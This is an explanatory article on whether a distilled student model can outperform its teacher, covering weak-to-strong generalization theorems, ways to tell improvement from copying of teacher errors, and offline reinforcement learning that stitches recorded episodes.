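# Can a student policy exceed the teacher it was distilled from, and how to tell improvement from copying

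## What it means for a student to exceed its teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues trained a small model to match the predictions of a large ensemble, a group of models that pool their predictions. The purpose was compression, since a large model can be too slow or expensive to serve to many users, and a small one that gives nearly the same answers can replace it. The student doesn't need to outperform the teacher for this purpose, and a faithful copy is the best realistic outcome.

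Developers now also use older models to help build newer ones, as *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a research summary from Claude's developer Anthropic, points out. A successor that only matched its predecessor would not be worth building. People may also soon have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the more capable system. Here the student starts out more capable than its teacher, so copying the teacher faithfully would be a failure, because the strong model would have learned to behave like a weak one.

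### The terms, and a household example

A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, describes an agent that feeds its current state to a policy, takes the resulting action, and receives a new observation from its environment. A reward function scores each action in each state, and the agent's designer wants the policy with the highest expected total reward. This definition of a policy also covers an image classifier, which acts once by choosing a label, and a language model, whose action is the next word or piece of a word.

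ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of a household in which an agent carries out tasks. *ALFWorld* (2020), the paper that introduced it, adapted the tasks from a visual simulator so that one text command stands for several physical movements. A typical goal is to put a cooled lettuce on a countertop, and one command along the way might be "cool lettuce 1 with fridge 1" (*WALL-E 2.0*, 2025). The reward can be one if the agent completes the goal and zero if it fails. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma language model (the student) under a much larger Gemma model (the teacher). The student completed 16.5% of these tasks before this training, and the teacher completed 68.9%.

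The simplest way to use such a teacher is behaviour cloning, which records the teacher at work and trains the student to repeat the recorded action in each recorded situation. The situation is the input and the action is its label. Cloning ignores rewards, so a poor episode counts as much as a good one unless someone filters the recordings first. The teacher can also be a person. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe cloning as a foundation of today's large-scale robot control, where the demonstrators are often people.

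A recorded action is a hard label, which keeps only the teacher's choice. But most models compute a probability for every possible action before one is chosen, and *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) trained students on those full probabilities, which it called soft targets. In the paper's example, a teacher shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, yet one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and that ratio carries information about how the teacher generalizes. So that such small probabilities affect training, the method divides the model's raw scores by a "temperature" above one before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distribution. The inputs need no correct labels, since the teacher supplies the targets. Researchers use the word distillation for training on either hard labels or soft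 targets, and a teacher label is whatever the teacher assigned, right or wrong.

Offline data are situations, actions and sometimes rewards recorded beforehand, with no new interaction during training. They may come from the teacher, people or another agent. If they include rewards, the student can learn things that cloning would miss. Suppose one recorded agent searched three rooms before finding the fridge and another walked straight to it. Behaviour cloning learns to do some of each, while offline reinforcement learning tries to learn which actions led to high reward, whoever took them. Murphy notes that it can therefore make use of mediocre recordings.

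### Why perfect imitation yields only the teacher

Take one situation, and write q(a) for the teacher's probability of action a and p(a) for the student's. The usual imitation loss is the cross-entropy,

L = −Σ q(a) log p(a),

summed over all actions. This equals a constant that depends only on the teacher, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a quantity that is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when p = q, and nowhere else. A student that got there in every situation would act as the teacher acts, mistakes included, and earn what the teacher earns. The correct answer does not appear in the formula. Neither does the reward.

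A perfect clone can only equal its teacher, but real students are imperfect, and their imperfections can help them do better. The common view is that a clone can at best match its demonstrator and will often do worse. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) lists this as a drawback of behavioural cloning. However, in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled an image classifier into a student of the same architecture and found that the student could score higher than the teacher. They considered this possible only because the student had failed to match the teacher. When they gave the student more examples to imitate, it matched the teacher more closely and its test accuracy fell.

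On a test with right and wrong answers, the student's lead over the teacher equals the share of cases where only the student is right, minus the share where only the teacher is right. Cases where they give the same output don't affect this difference. If the two agree on 95% of cases, the student can be at most five percentage points ahead, and only if it is right and the teacher is wrong every time they disagree. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) derives a similar result for numerical outputs, showing that as imitation becomes complete, the remaining error is exactly the teacher's error. A falling distillation loss therefore doesn't prove success, because it falls just as much when the teacher is wrong.

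The imitation loss can fall even while the student gets worse. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a task that requires two correct decisions. The teacher gets each right with probability 0.83, so it succeeds 68.9% of the time. The student starts at 0.99 on one decision and 0.10 on the other, so it succeeds 9.9% of the time. Imitation pulls both probabilities towards 0.83. If the weak decision improves much faster than the strong one declines, the student is good at both for a while. With update rates chosen for illustration, its success rate peaks at 82.0% and then falls back to 68.9%, while the imitation loss falls throughout. The real household student followed a similar path, rising to 82.8% and ending training at 73.7%.

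In simulated robotics tasks, Park and Levine trained cloned policies whose success generally held up or improved even though their loss on held-out recordings kept growing, which is the textbook sign of overfitting. They have no definitive explanation.

The argument about perfect imitation also assumes that the student samples its actions from the probabilities it has learned. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a student trained on several experts who all label the same kind of inputs. A perfect imitator learns the average of the experts' distributions, so if it samples from that average, its expected reward is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best expert's. If it instead always takes its most probable action, the result is close to a majority vote, which can outperform every expert when they make different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu,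 Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each correct on only 20% of the facts in an invented world. The model was right more than 80% of the time when it gave its most probable answer, but stayed close to 20% when it sampled from its learned probabilities. The gain therefore came from how the model picked its answers after training. A single teacher that errs at random would gain from the same rule, which is a reason to have teacher and student pick their actions in the same way when comparing them.

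Any lead over the teacher, then, has to come from somewhere other than the imitation target. The candidates are:

- The student may already have the ability from earlier training, so that the teacher's labels merely draw it out.
- The teacher's errors may be hard for the student to fit, in which case it picks up the regular part of the teacher's behaviour and leaves some of the mistakes behind.
- Training may include information that the teacher did not supply, such as rewards, correct labels or recordings of other agents.
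- The teacher, or a group of teachers, may act inconsistently, and the student's most probable action averages the inconsistencies away.

### Four claims that sound alike

"The student improved" can mean any of these:

- It is better than it was before training.
- It is better than a behaviour-cloned copy, which is the same starting model trained only to repeat recorded actions.
- It is better than its teacher.
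- It is as good as the ceiling model, which is the same student trained on correct labels.

Suppose a student scores 40 before training and 66 after distillation, while a behaviour-cloned copy scores 60, the teacher 72, and a ceiling model 80. The student's developers can truthfully report a 26-point gain and a win over behaviour cloning, the standard method, even though the student still scores six points below its teacher.

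Distilled students often improve but still score below their teacher. On ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments, the small Gemma model of Zhong and colleagues improved from 22.6% to 53.9%, while the teacher scored 61.1%. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports distillation runs on mathematics problems in which every student's average accuracy rose but remained below the teacher's. When teacher and student both answered without extended reasoning, the largest student reached 92% of the teacher's accuracy and the smallest reached 55%.

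Even whether a student is "better than before training" depends on the measure. In those same mathematics runs, a single attempt after distillation never did as well as the best of many attempts by the same student beforehand. Much of the gain was in reliability, with students solving on the first try problems they could already solve some of the time. A gain over the starting point is also not guaranteed. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), which covers teaching small models to reproduce a larger model's written reasoning, recommends always checking for a gain before considering which teacher to use.

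The ceiling model is not always the best performer on the list. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to recognize handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on the correct labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets. Learning from the teacher therefore helped the smaller network a great deal, but not enough to beat the teacher. The 146-error network had no protection against overfitting, so a more careful baseline would probably have narrowed the gap. The student's ceiling is often below the teacher's performance in compression, but above it when a strong student learns from a weak teacher. In that second case, the student can beat the teacher by a good margin and still fall well short of its ceiling, as happened in most of the OpenAI experiments.

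### Copying

A student copies when it reproduces the teacher's outputs because they are the teacher's, including the wrong ones. If the teacher had answered differently, a copying student would have too, but a student that had worked out the answer for itself would not.

Agreement alone cannot show whether a student has copied its teacher, since two good models will often agree even when trained independently. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. The middle model therefore looks like the better copy of the strongest, even though neither of the other two was trained to copy it.

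Shared errors are stronger evidence of copying, and a student can share many of them while beating its teacher. Suppose the teacher answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. The student gets 67 of those 70 right, corrects 12 of the teacher's 30 mistakes, and repeats the other 18. It scores 79, nine points above the teacher, despite repeating more than half of the teacher's mistakes. The two agree on 85 questions, and since the teacher was right on only 70, at least 15 of the shared answers must be wrong, even before anyone checks individual questions. Burns and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. Students that outscored their teachers also agreed with them more often than the teachers were right, which the researchers took as a sign that the students were imitating some of the errors.

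Copying can also undo an improvement the student has already made. At its best point in training, the household student completed 57.4% of the tasks that its teacher usually failed, but by the end it completed 38.8%. Zhong and colleagues traced most of this loss to continued imitation, which trained away actions that had worked for the student but that the teacher rarely chose.

In the yes-or-no example, the 18 repeated mistakes are the worrying ones for someone supervising a more capable system. The teacher gave the same answers, so it cannot catch these mistakes by comparing the student's answers with its own.

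## When a student trained only on a teacher's labels can beat it

A student trained only on its teacher's labels gets no direct signal about which labels are wrong. If it still outperforms the teacher, something must have made the wrong labels harder to learn than the right ones. Since 2024, researchers have proved several results about what can cause this, mostly for models far simpler than a language model. The conditions these results require are worth checking before training, because there may be no correct answers to test the student against afterwards.

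### Errors the student cannot represent

Suppose the price of a house depends only on its floor area. A teacher model exaggerates the effect of floor area and also gives some weight to the colour of the front door, which is unrelated to anything else. The student has no input for door colour, so it can't reproduce that mistake, but it does learn to exaggerate the effect of floor area.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem about models that predict numbers. Call the true function G, the teacher's function T and the trained student's function S. The distance d between two functions is the average squared difference between their outputs. That gives three quantities:

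- d(T, G) is the teacher's error.
- d(S, G) is the student's error.
- d(S, T) is the misfit, the error that remains when the trained student is compared with the teacher's labels.

Let V be the set of all functions the student could learn. In the standard case, a pretrained network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and training adjusts only the weights of a final layer that outputs a weighted sum of those numbers. V is then convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in V is also in V.

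With unlimited teacher labels, training picks the function in V that lies closest to T. In geometric terms S is the projection of T onto V, like the point on a floor directly below a lamp. If the truth G is itself in V, then

d(S, G) ≤ d(T, G) − d(S, T).

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. The proof has three steps, where E is the average over inputs.

1. Split the teacher's error. Since G − T = (G − S) + (S − T), squaring and averaging gives d(T, G) = d(S, G) + d(S, T) + 2E[(G − S)(S − T)]. The theorem follows if the last term is not negative.
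2. Move the student a little towards the truth. For any t between 0 and 1, the function S + t(G − S) is a weighted average of S and G. Both are in V, so by convexity the new function is too. S is already the closest function in V to the teacher, so the new one can't be closer: d(S + t(G − S), T) ≥ d(S, T).
3. Expand that inequality. It becomes t²·d(S, G) + 2t·E[(G − S)(S − T)] ≥ 0. Divide by t and let t shrink to zero. The first term vanishes, which leaves E[(G − S)(S − T)] ≥ 0, as step 1 requires.

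If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.15, the student's error is at most 0.10. In the house example, door colour could account for the 0.15 and floor area for the 0.10. The student's error would then be exactly 0.10. When V contains every weighted sum of the student's features, the student can move away from the truth as freely as towards it, so the extra term in step 1 must be zero.

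Charikar and colleagues' experiments fit this closely. In one, the true function came from a randomly initialized five-layer network, the teacher had two layers and the student had eight. Across 100 tasks, the student's gain almost exactly equaled its misfit. They saw the same pattern when predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility.

The theorem also implies no improvement when the student can represent the teacher's function exactly, because the misfit is then zero and the student is a copy. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, object that this makes the theorem a strange explanation of how a stronger student beats its teacher, since a student that cannot fit its teacher may not be the stronger model and may only have different inductive biases.

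### Where the misfit theorem stops working

The most important assumption is that V contains the truth. Suppose house prices also depend on location, which the teacher uses but the student doesn't have as an input. The student then discards correct information from the teacher's labels, and the misfit measures how much accuracy it loses. Charikar and colleagues showed this by swapping the two roles, so that the model with the better representation taught the one with the worse. The student was less accurate than the teacher by about the size of the misfit.

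Cutting the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each produced the same result without any swap. With so little data, the eight-layer network learned a worse representation than the two-layer network, and its misfit became a loss. A bigger student is therefore not automatically stronger in the sense the theorem requires.

If V only approximates the true function, a weaker version of the theorem holds. Let ε be the error of the best function in V. The bound on the student's error then grows by terms of order √ε, plus others that shrink as the number of labels grows. Because of the square root, even a small ε can loosen the bound considerably. In the example above, with teacher error 0.25 and misfit 0.15, if ε is 0.01, the inequalities in the proof guarantee only that the student's error is at most about 0.31, even with unlimited labels. That limit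 is worse than the teacher's error, so the student may well still improve on the teacher, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

The molecule experiments show how loosely the bound can hold in practice. Charikar and colleagues trained the same student under eight teachers and computed teacher error minus misfit for each. On one dataset the smallest value was 0.90, but the student with that value had an actual error of 1.07. On another, four of the eight values were negative, which is impossible for an error. The values were more useful for ranking the students, and the student with the smallest value was the best one on two of the three datasets. But computing the value requires the teacher's true error, so misfit alone cannot establish that a student beat its teacher.

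Convexity matters because of step 2. Suppose the truth is always 0, the teacher always answers 0.6, and the student can only answer 0 to everything or 1 to everything. The student's closest option to the teacher is 1, so the misfit is 0.16 and the teacher's error is 0.36. By the formula, the student's error should be at most 0.20, but it is 1. Training all the layers of a neural network generally gives a set that isn't convex. Still, the gain kept tracking the misfit when Charikar and colleagues made V non-convex by adding each of three common nonlinear functions after the final layer, so convexity is sufficient for the result but evidently not always necessary.

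The theorem also covers only squared error, while classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar guarantee for numerical predictions under a loss based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, with an added assumption about the models' confidence. For classification, it instead proves that the student's gain over its teacher cannot exceed a constant times the square root of the disagreement between them, when both error and disagreement are measured by that divergence. The paper gives a similar limit for calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so a student that imitates an overconfident teacher closely enough will be overconfident too.

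### Mistakes surrounded by correct labels

For classification, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a more useful account. Its example is a crude teacher that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" appears more often. Otherwise, it gives no label.

The teacher mislabels a positive review that praises a "horrible" villain, but labels it correctly when "horrible" is changed to "incredible". A student that gives both versions the same label has to disagree with the teacher on one of them. If most of the mislabeled reviews have many correctly labeled neighbours like this, such a student can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes without also getting many of the correctly labeled reviews wrong.

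A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words occur, not their order, can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then matches the teacher perfectly without learning anything about films. Lang and colleagues avoided this by training a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents sentences with similar meanings by similar numbers.

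In the theorem, a student is robust on an example if it gives all of that example's neighbours the same label. Neighbours can be any examples that ought to be treated alike, such as paraphrases. Expansion measures how many of the mislabeled examples are neighbours of correctly labeled ones. The condition applies to any large enough group of correctly labeled examples that a student also gets right and is robust on. The share of all mislabeled examples that neighbour the group must be more than c times the group's share of all correctly labeled examples. With c = 0.8, a group containing half of the correctly labeled examples must have more than 40% of the mislabeled ones as neighbours.

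Now consider the labeled examples that truly belong to one class. Let α be the share that the teacher gets wrong, which must be below one half. Let m be the share on which student and teacher disagree, and r the share on which the student isn't robust. Then

student error ≤ m + α(1 − 1.5c) + 2αr/(1 − 2α),

provided that the share of examples where the student either disagrees with the teacher or isn't robust is at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4.

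Without expansion, c is zero and the bound is no better than m + α, so the student could be wrong wherever the teacher is wrong and also wherever the two disagree. Expansion lowers the bound by 1.5cα, so a fully robust student is guaranteed to beat its teacher as long as m, its rate of disagreement with the teacher, is less than 1.5cα.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews from the IMDb website. The student figures are the worst of five training runs.

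| | Negative reviews (class 0) | Positive reviews (class 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error, α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement with teacher, m | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's actual error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

On negative reviews, m was below 1.5cα (0.12 against 0.14), and the student made well under half as many errors as its teacher. On positive reviews, m was above 1.5cα (0.29 against 0.25), and the student did slightly worse than its teacher. The 0.05 in the table comes from a tighter version of the theorem; the formula above gives 0.09 for a fully robust student.

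The theory separated the class with a gain from the class without one, which is encouraging. But this is a single dataset with a two-word teacher, and measuring c required correct labels to identify the teacher's mistakes. Checking every possible group of examples is also infeasible, so the researchers took the smallest value from a random sample of groups, and the true expansion could be lower.

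The definition allows a rough check for expansion without correct labels, by paraphrasing a sample of inputs and counting how often the teacher's answer changes. If it never changes, every mistake has only other mistakes as neighbours, and there is no expansion to rely on. If it changes often, the teacher is at least inconsistent in a way that a student could average out. The same theory covers examples that the teacher left unlabeled.

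### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

A student able to represent all of its teacher's mistakes can still avoid some of them if training stops early enough. Medvedev and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks whose first layer is random and frozen, so training adjusts only the output weights. The teacher has unlimited correct labels, and its remaining errors come from having too few hidden units. The student has far more units and is trained only on the teacher's labels.

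Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns some parts of a function faster than others. One can break the teacher's function into components, each with its own learning speed λ. After training for a time t, the student has learned a fraction

1 − e^(−λt)

of each. Suppose the truth lies in a component with λ = 1, and the teacher's mistakes lie in components with λ = 0.01. At t = 5 the student has learned 99% of the truth and 5% of the mistakes. At t = 500 it has learned more than 99% of both, and has become a copy of its teacher.

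Stopping early helps only if the student learns the true function faster than the teacher's mistakes. If it learned the mistakes faster, stopping early would keep them and lose some of the truth. Medvedev and colleagues assume that the true function lies in the components the student learns quickly, and prove that most of a large enough teacher's error lies in those it learns slowly.

The student's error can be much smaller than the teacher's. If errors are scaled so that a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1, the student's error in one family of linear networks is roughly proportional to the square of the teacher's. For networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, the researchers proved an exponent of 1.49 instead of 2 under a common but unproven assumption, and measured 1.85 in simulations.

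They also proved that no stopping time can do better than squaring:

student error ≥ ¾ × (teacher error)².

A teacher with an error of 0.25 can't produce a student with an error much below 0.05. A teacher with an error of 0.9, which has learned almost nothing, can't produce one below 0.6. Training a chain of students, each on the previous one's labels, lowers this floor only to a quarter of the square of the teacher's error, however long the chain is. The proof applies to these random-feature networks, and nobody has shown that language models obey the same limit. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a good student can make up for a weak teacher that is barely better than guessing.

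In the OpenAI weak-to-strong experiments, stopping training at the right time also helped considerably, but a falling imitation loss doesn't show when that is. Without correct labels, the most defensible choice is to find a good stopping time on a similar task that has them, and to fix it in advance.

### Removing noise that the teacher learned

A teacher trained on a small or noisy set of correct labels will have learned some of the noise. The usual protection is regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. (This λ is unrelated to the learning speed above.) Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyzed the case where teacher and student are both ridge regressions.

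In their setting the best penalty for the teacher is the variance of the label noise times the number of input features, divided by the number of training examples. With a noise variance of 1, 500 features and 2,000 examples, it comes to 0.25. If the teacher's penalty is at or above this value, no student with the same kind of penalty can beat it. If the teacher's penalty is too small, the student can make up for it with a penalty of its own:

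- If the student has more examples than features, any small enough positive penalty gives a gain.
- If it has fewer examples than features, the penalty has to fall within a certain range, and for some teachers no such range exists.

So this kind of gain exists only because someone tuned the teacher badly. A developer who controls the teacher could retune it instead of distilling it. This is also a reason to be cautious about reported gains, since a student that beats a carelessly trained teacher may only be making up for the teacher's poor tuning.

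A student can beat an optimally tuned teacher if the student's regularization suits the task better than the teacher's. Moniri and Hassani modelled a student that had learned roughly the right direction in pretraining and whose penalty was lighter on weights in that direction. The closer the pretrained direction was to the true one, the larger the benefit. In their simulations with an optimally tuned teacher, a poorly aligned student never beat the teacher, whatever the student's penalty.

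It also helps if the teacher and student solve the task in different ways. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of recognizing a car's make. One model might go by the logo, which is simple, and another by the shape of the whole car, which is complicated. If the teacher goes by shape, its mistakes come from quirks in how it learned about shapes. Those mistakes look random to a student that goes by logos, so they average out over many examples.

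Dong and colleagues count how many independent features each model effectively uses for the task, which they call its intrinsic dimension. Say the teacher uses w of them, the student uses s, and k measures the overlap between the two sets. If the teacher labels N examples for the student, then the part of the student's error that comes from noise in the teacher's training labels, as a fraction of the same part of the teacher's error, is

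[k + (s/N)(w − k)] / w.

In their simulations, w was 200 and s was 100. If we take N to be 10,000 for illustration, an overlap of 10 leaves the student with about 6% of the teacher's noise error, and an overlap of 90 leaves about 46%. More labels would barely help, because the error in the shared features passes to the student in full. With infinitely many labels, the two figures would still be 5% and 45%.

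The formula covers only errors from noise, and assumes that both models could do the task well with enough good data. When the simulated noise was low, the student sometimes failed to beat its teacher. At the higher overlap, the student did beat its teacher, but it would have done even better if trained directly on the small set of correct labels used to train the teacher. If that set is still available, it makes sense to try training the student on it before using the teacher.

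### Combining the teacher's skill with the student's own

The explanations so far are about how a student avoids repeating its teacher's mistakes. A student may also have abilities that the teacher lacks, and need the teacher only to learn what the task is. Moniri and Hassani use the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. That takes vocabulary and grammar, which are easy to learn but specific to the language, and logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful everywhere. A small teacher trained on the language may learn the vocabulary and grammar but not the reasoning, while a large student may have already learned to reason in pretraining and need only the vocabulary and grammar.

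In the mathematical version, the correct answer is the sum of an easy function and a hard one, each depending on a different direction in the input. After one step of training on correct labels, the teacher's weights line up with the easy direction but not the hard one. The student's weights line up with the hard direction from the start, and after one step of training on the teacher's labels, they line up with both.

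Of these models, this one is probably the closest to how people imagine a large language model learning from a small one. But the theorem shows only that the student's weights contain both directions after a single training step, not that the student's error is lower than the teacher's. Moniri and Hassani warn that further training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard skill, since those labels don't reinforce it.

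### When to expect no gain

The clearest case of a student that copies its teacher is one that can fit every one of the teacher's mistakes, has unlimited labels, and trains until it has fitted them. A Bayesian calculation shows how quickly even a student with excellent prior knowledge can learn the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the student compares two explanations of its labels. In the first, the labels are the truth with a random 10% flipped. In the second, they come from a particular rule, which happens to be the teacher's, mistakes included. The student starts with odds of a billion to one in favour of the first.

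Each correct label raises the odds of the teacher's rule by a factor of 1/0.9. Each wrong label raises them by a factor of 10, because the mistake was certain under the teacher's rule but had only a 10% chance under the random explanation. After 100 labels, ten of them wrong, the combined factor is about 10¹⁴, which puts the student's odds at more than 100,000 to one in favour of imitating its teacher.

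Real students can avoid copying the teacher's errors if the teacher's exact rule is not among the explanations available to them. Even a student larger than the teacher may lack that rule, because reproducing another system's quirks can take much more capacity than the system itself has. But this protection should weaken as students grow. It should also weaken if the student's pretraining data contained a lot of text written by the teacher or similar models, since imitating the teacher would then be a familiar pattern.

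One possible remedy is to treat each teacher label as weak evidence and to limit the labels' total influence, so that later labels count for less and less. Without the limit, weakening each label would only delay the outcome, because a thousand small shifts in the odds can add up to the same total as a hundred large ones. If all the labels together could never shift the odds by more than a factor of a million, the student in the example would still favour the truth by a thousand to one. Early stopping is a crude way to set such a limit. The idea is still a sketch rather than a formal proposal, and there is no agreed way to measure how much evidence a training step provides.

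A student is also less likely to beat its teacher when the teacher's mistakes follow a simple rule. Suppose a teacher takes every sarcastic review literally. The reviews most similar to a sarcastic one are mostly sarcastic too, and the teacher has mislabeled them as well, so a student that treats similar reviews alike will learn the mistake more thoroughly. The teacher's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its mistakes follow such a rule, and two teachers that are each wrong 10% of the time can differ completely in how much a student can correct.

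A student can't supply knowledge it lacks. This is the usual situation in compression, where the teacher's labels that the student fails to fit are more likely to be correct than mistaken. Large students can have the same problem. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on weaker models' solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and it gained no mathematical ability from them.

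Somerstep and colleagues proved a more general negative result in the same paper. They treat a strong model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as different personas, each of which would answer a question in its own way. The teacher's labels indicate which concept the task calls for, but they are biased. A student trained on such labels settles at an error above zero, however many labels it is trained on, and mixing in some of its original training data doesn't help.

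This is consistent with the misfit theorem, which rules out reaching the ceiling by adding more labels of the same kind. A student whose error settles at 0.10 has not converged to the truth, but it has beaten a teacher with an error of 0.25.

Somerstep and colleagues also studied label refinement, in which the strong model rewrites the teacher's labels and then trains on the rewritten ones. Refinement helps, but some bias remains because the strong model still gives some weight to the wrong concepts. They proved that a different procedure, which uses the teacher's labels only to identify the right concept and then takes the answers from the strong model itself, can converge to the truth. In a small experiment, they tried to teach GPT-4o mini a persona with labels from four weaker models. Direct training on the labels lowered its accuracy, refinement kept the accuracy but only partly transferred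 the persona, and the identification procedure kept the accuracy and transferred the persona. They say the procedure may not be practical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Still, the results suggest that a weak teacher is more useful for showing what is wanted than for supplying the answers.

### What to check before training

With no rewards or correct labels to rely on, a gain over the teacher is plausible if most of these hold:

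- **The teacher is clearly better than chance.** Its error should be below one half within every class, and preferably far below.
- **The student knows something relevant that the teacher doesn't.** Look for better results than the teacher's on related tasks that do have correct answers. Size alone is weak evidence.
- **The teacher's mistakes are scattered.** Paraphrase some inputs and see whether its answers change. If they never do, expect the student to inherit its mistakes.
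- **The two models work differently.** A student that relies on the same features as its teacher will inherit most of its noise.
- **Something prevents a complete fit.** This can be a frozen representation, a penalty or a stopping time, chosen before training and preferably on a similar task.
- **The teacher is properly tuned.** Otherwise the student may only be repairing a fault that retraining the teacher would have fixed.

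## What offline data can add to a teacher's guidance

A student trained only on a teacher's labels can improve on the teacher only by not copying some of the teacher's mistakes or by using abilities it already has. Recorded episodes can add information about how each attempt turned out and what happened when someone acted differently from the teacher. With that information, a student can outperform everyone whose attempts were recorded, and can even succeed from starting points where every recorded attempt failed.

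### Joining recorded episodes

Suppose a maze has two starting points, X and Y, and the paths from both meet at a junction. One recorded agent started at X, turned left at the junction and hit a dead end. Another started at Y, turned right and reached the goal, earning a reward of 1.

A clone whose only input is its present position has one example of each turn, so it goes left half the time and right half the time. It therefore reaches the goal half the time from either starting point. The recorded agent failed from X and succeeded from Y, so the clone does better from X, worse from Y, and the same on average. A clone with a memory of its starting point would copy each recording and always fail from X.

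An offline reinforcement learner can do better by estimating the value of each action, meaning the total reward to expect from taking it and then acting as well as possible. It works backwards with the rule

value of an action = immediate reward + value of the best action in the next state.

If we ignore the slight discount that most methods apply to later rewards, turning right at the junction is worth 1 and turning left is worth 0. Walking from X to the junction is also worth 1, because the best action there is to turn right. The learner always reaches the goal from X, though no recorded episode went from X to the goal.

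Researchers call this stitching. It needs rewards, since nothing else distinguishes the right turn from the left, and a point that both recordings pass through. Simpler methods get only part of the benefit. Filtered cloning copies only the episodes with the highest rewards, so it would learn to turn right. But it would discard the only recording that starts at X, leaving it nothing to copy there.

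Another shortcut is to estimate the value of the recorded behaviour and improve on it only once. Suppose the recordings also include a side door at X that leads to a prize of 0.6. The recorded agents turned right at the junction only half the time, so heading for the junction looks worth 0.5, and the learner takes the side door. A second round of estimates would put the junction's value at 1, because the learner now always turns right there.

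### Actions that nobody tried

Suppose the junction has a third passage that no recorded agent entered. A neural network will still produce a value for it, and if that value is 1.3, the learner will take the passage every time. Choosing the highest estimate favours estimates that are too high. An agent that could act in the maze would soon discover the mistake by trying the passage, but an offline learner has only the recorded data.

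Offline methods avoid unfamiliar actions. Conservative methods subtract a penalty from an action's value, and the penalty grows as the action gets rarer in the recordings. Policy-constraint methods keep the student's choices close to the recorded ones.

Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization*, derived a lower limit on how much a policy improves on a clone of the recorded behaviour. The limit is the improvement estimated from the recordings, minus two penalties. Both penalties are proportional to the largest difference, in any state, between the new policy's action probabilities and the clone's. The first is also proportional to the average difference, and the second to a measure of how poorly the clone fits the recordings. A policy identical to the clone has no penalty and no gain. A very different policy may have a large estimated gain, but the penalties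 can cancel it, so the guarantee favours small steps away from the clone.

### Recordings that rarely meet

The maze made it easy to join the two recordings because both agents passed through exactly the same junction. In most realistic tasks, two recordings never contain exactly the same state. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in a room, which almost never does. To join recordings that only come close to each other, a learner has to recognize that similar states have similar values.

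One test of this used an agent that moves boxes around a grid. In training, the agent moved boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter. In the test, it had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which takes two of the trips it had practised. A method that used the backwards rule above succeeded almost every time with one box but never with four. The agent often moved one box ahead of the others and created an arrangement it had never seen.

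Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the total reward that actually followed each action, did badly on this test even with one box. On a different test, where every arrangement was familiar and only the combination of start and goal was new, most of them did almost as well as in training. Bigger networks narrowed the gap between training and test for both kinds of method, and had a larger effect than switching methods. These agents gathered 500 million steps of fresh experience as they learned, so the experiment is evidence about joining in general, not about learning from a fixed set of recordings, which is probably harder.

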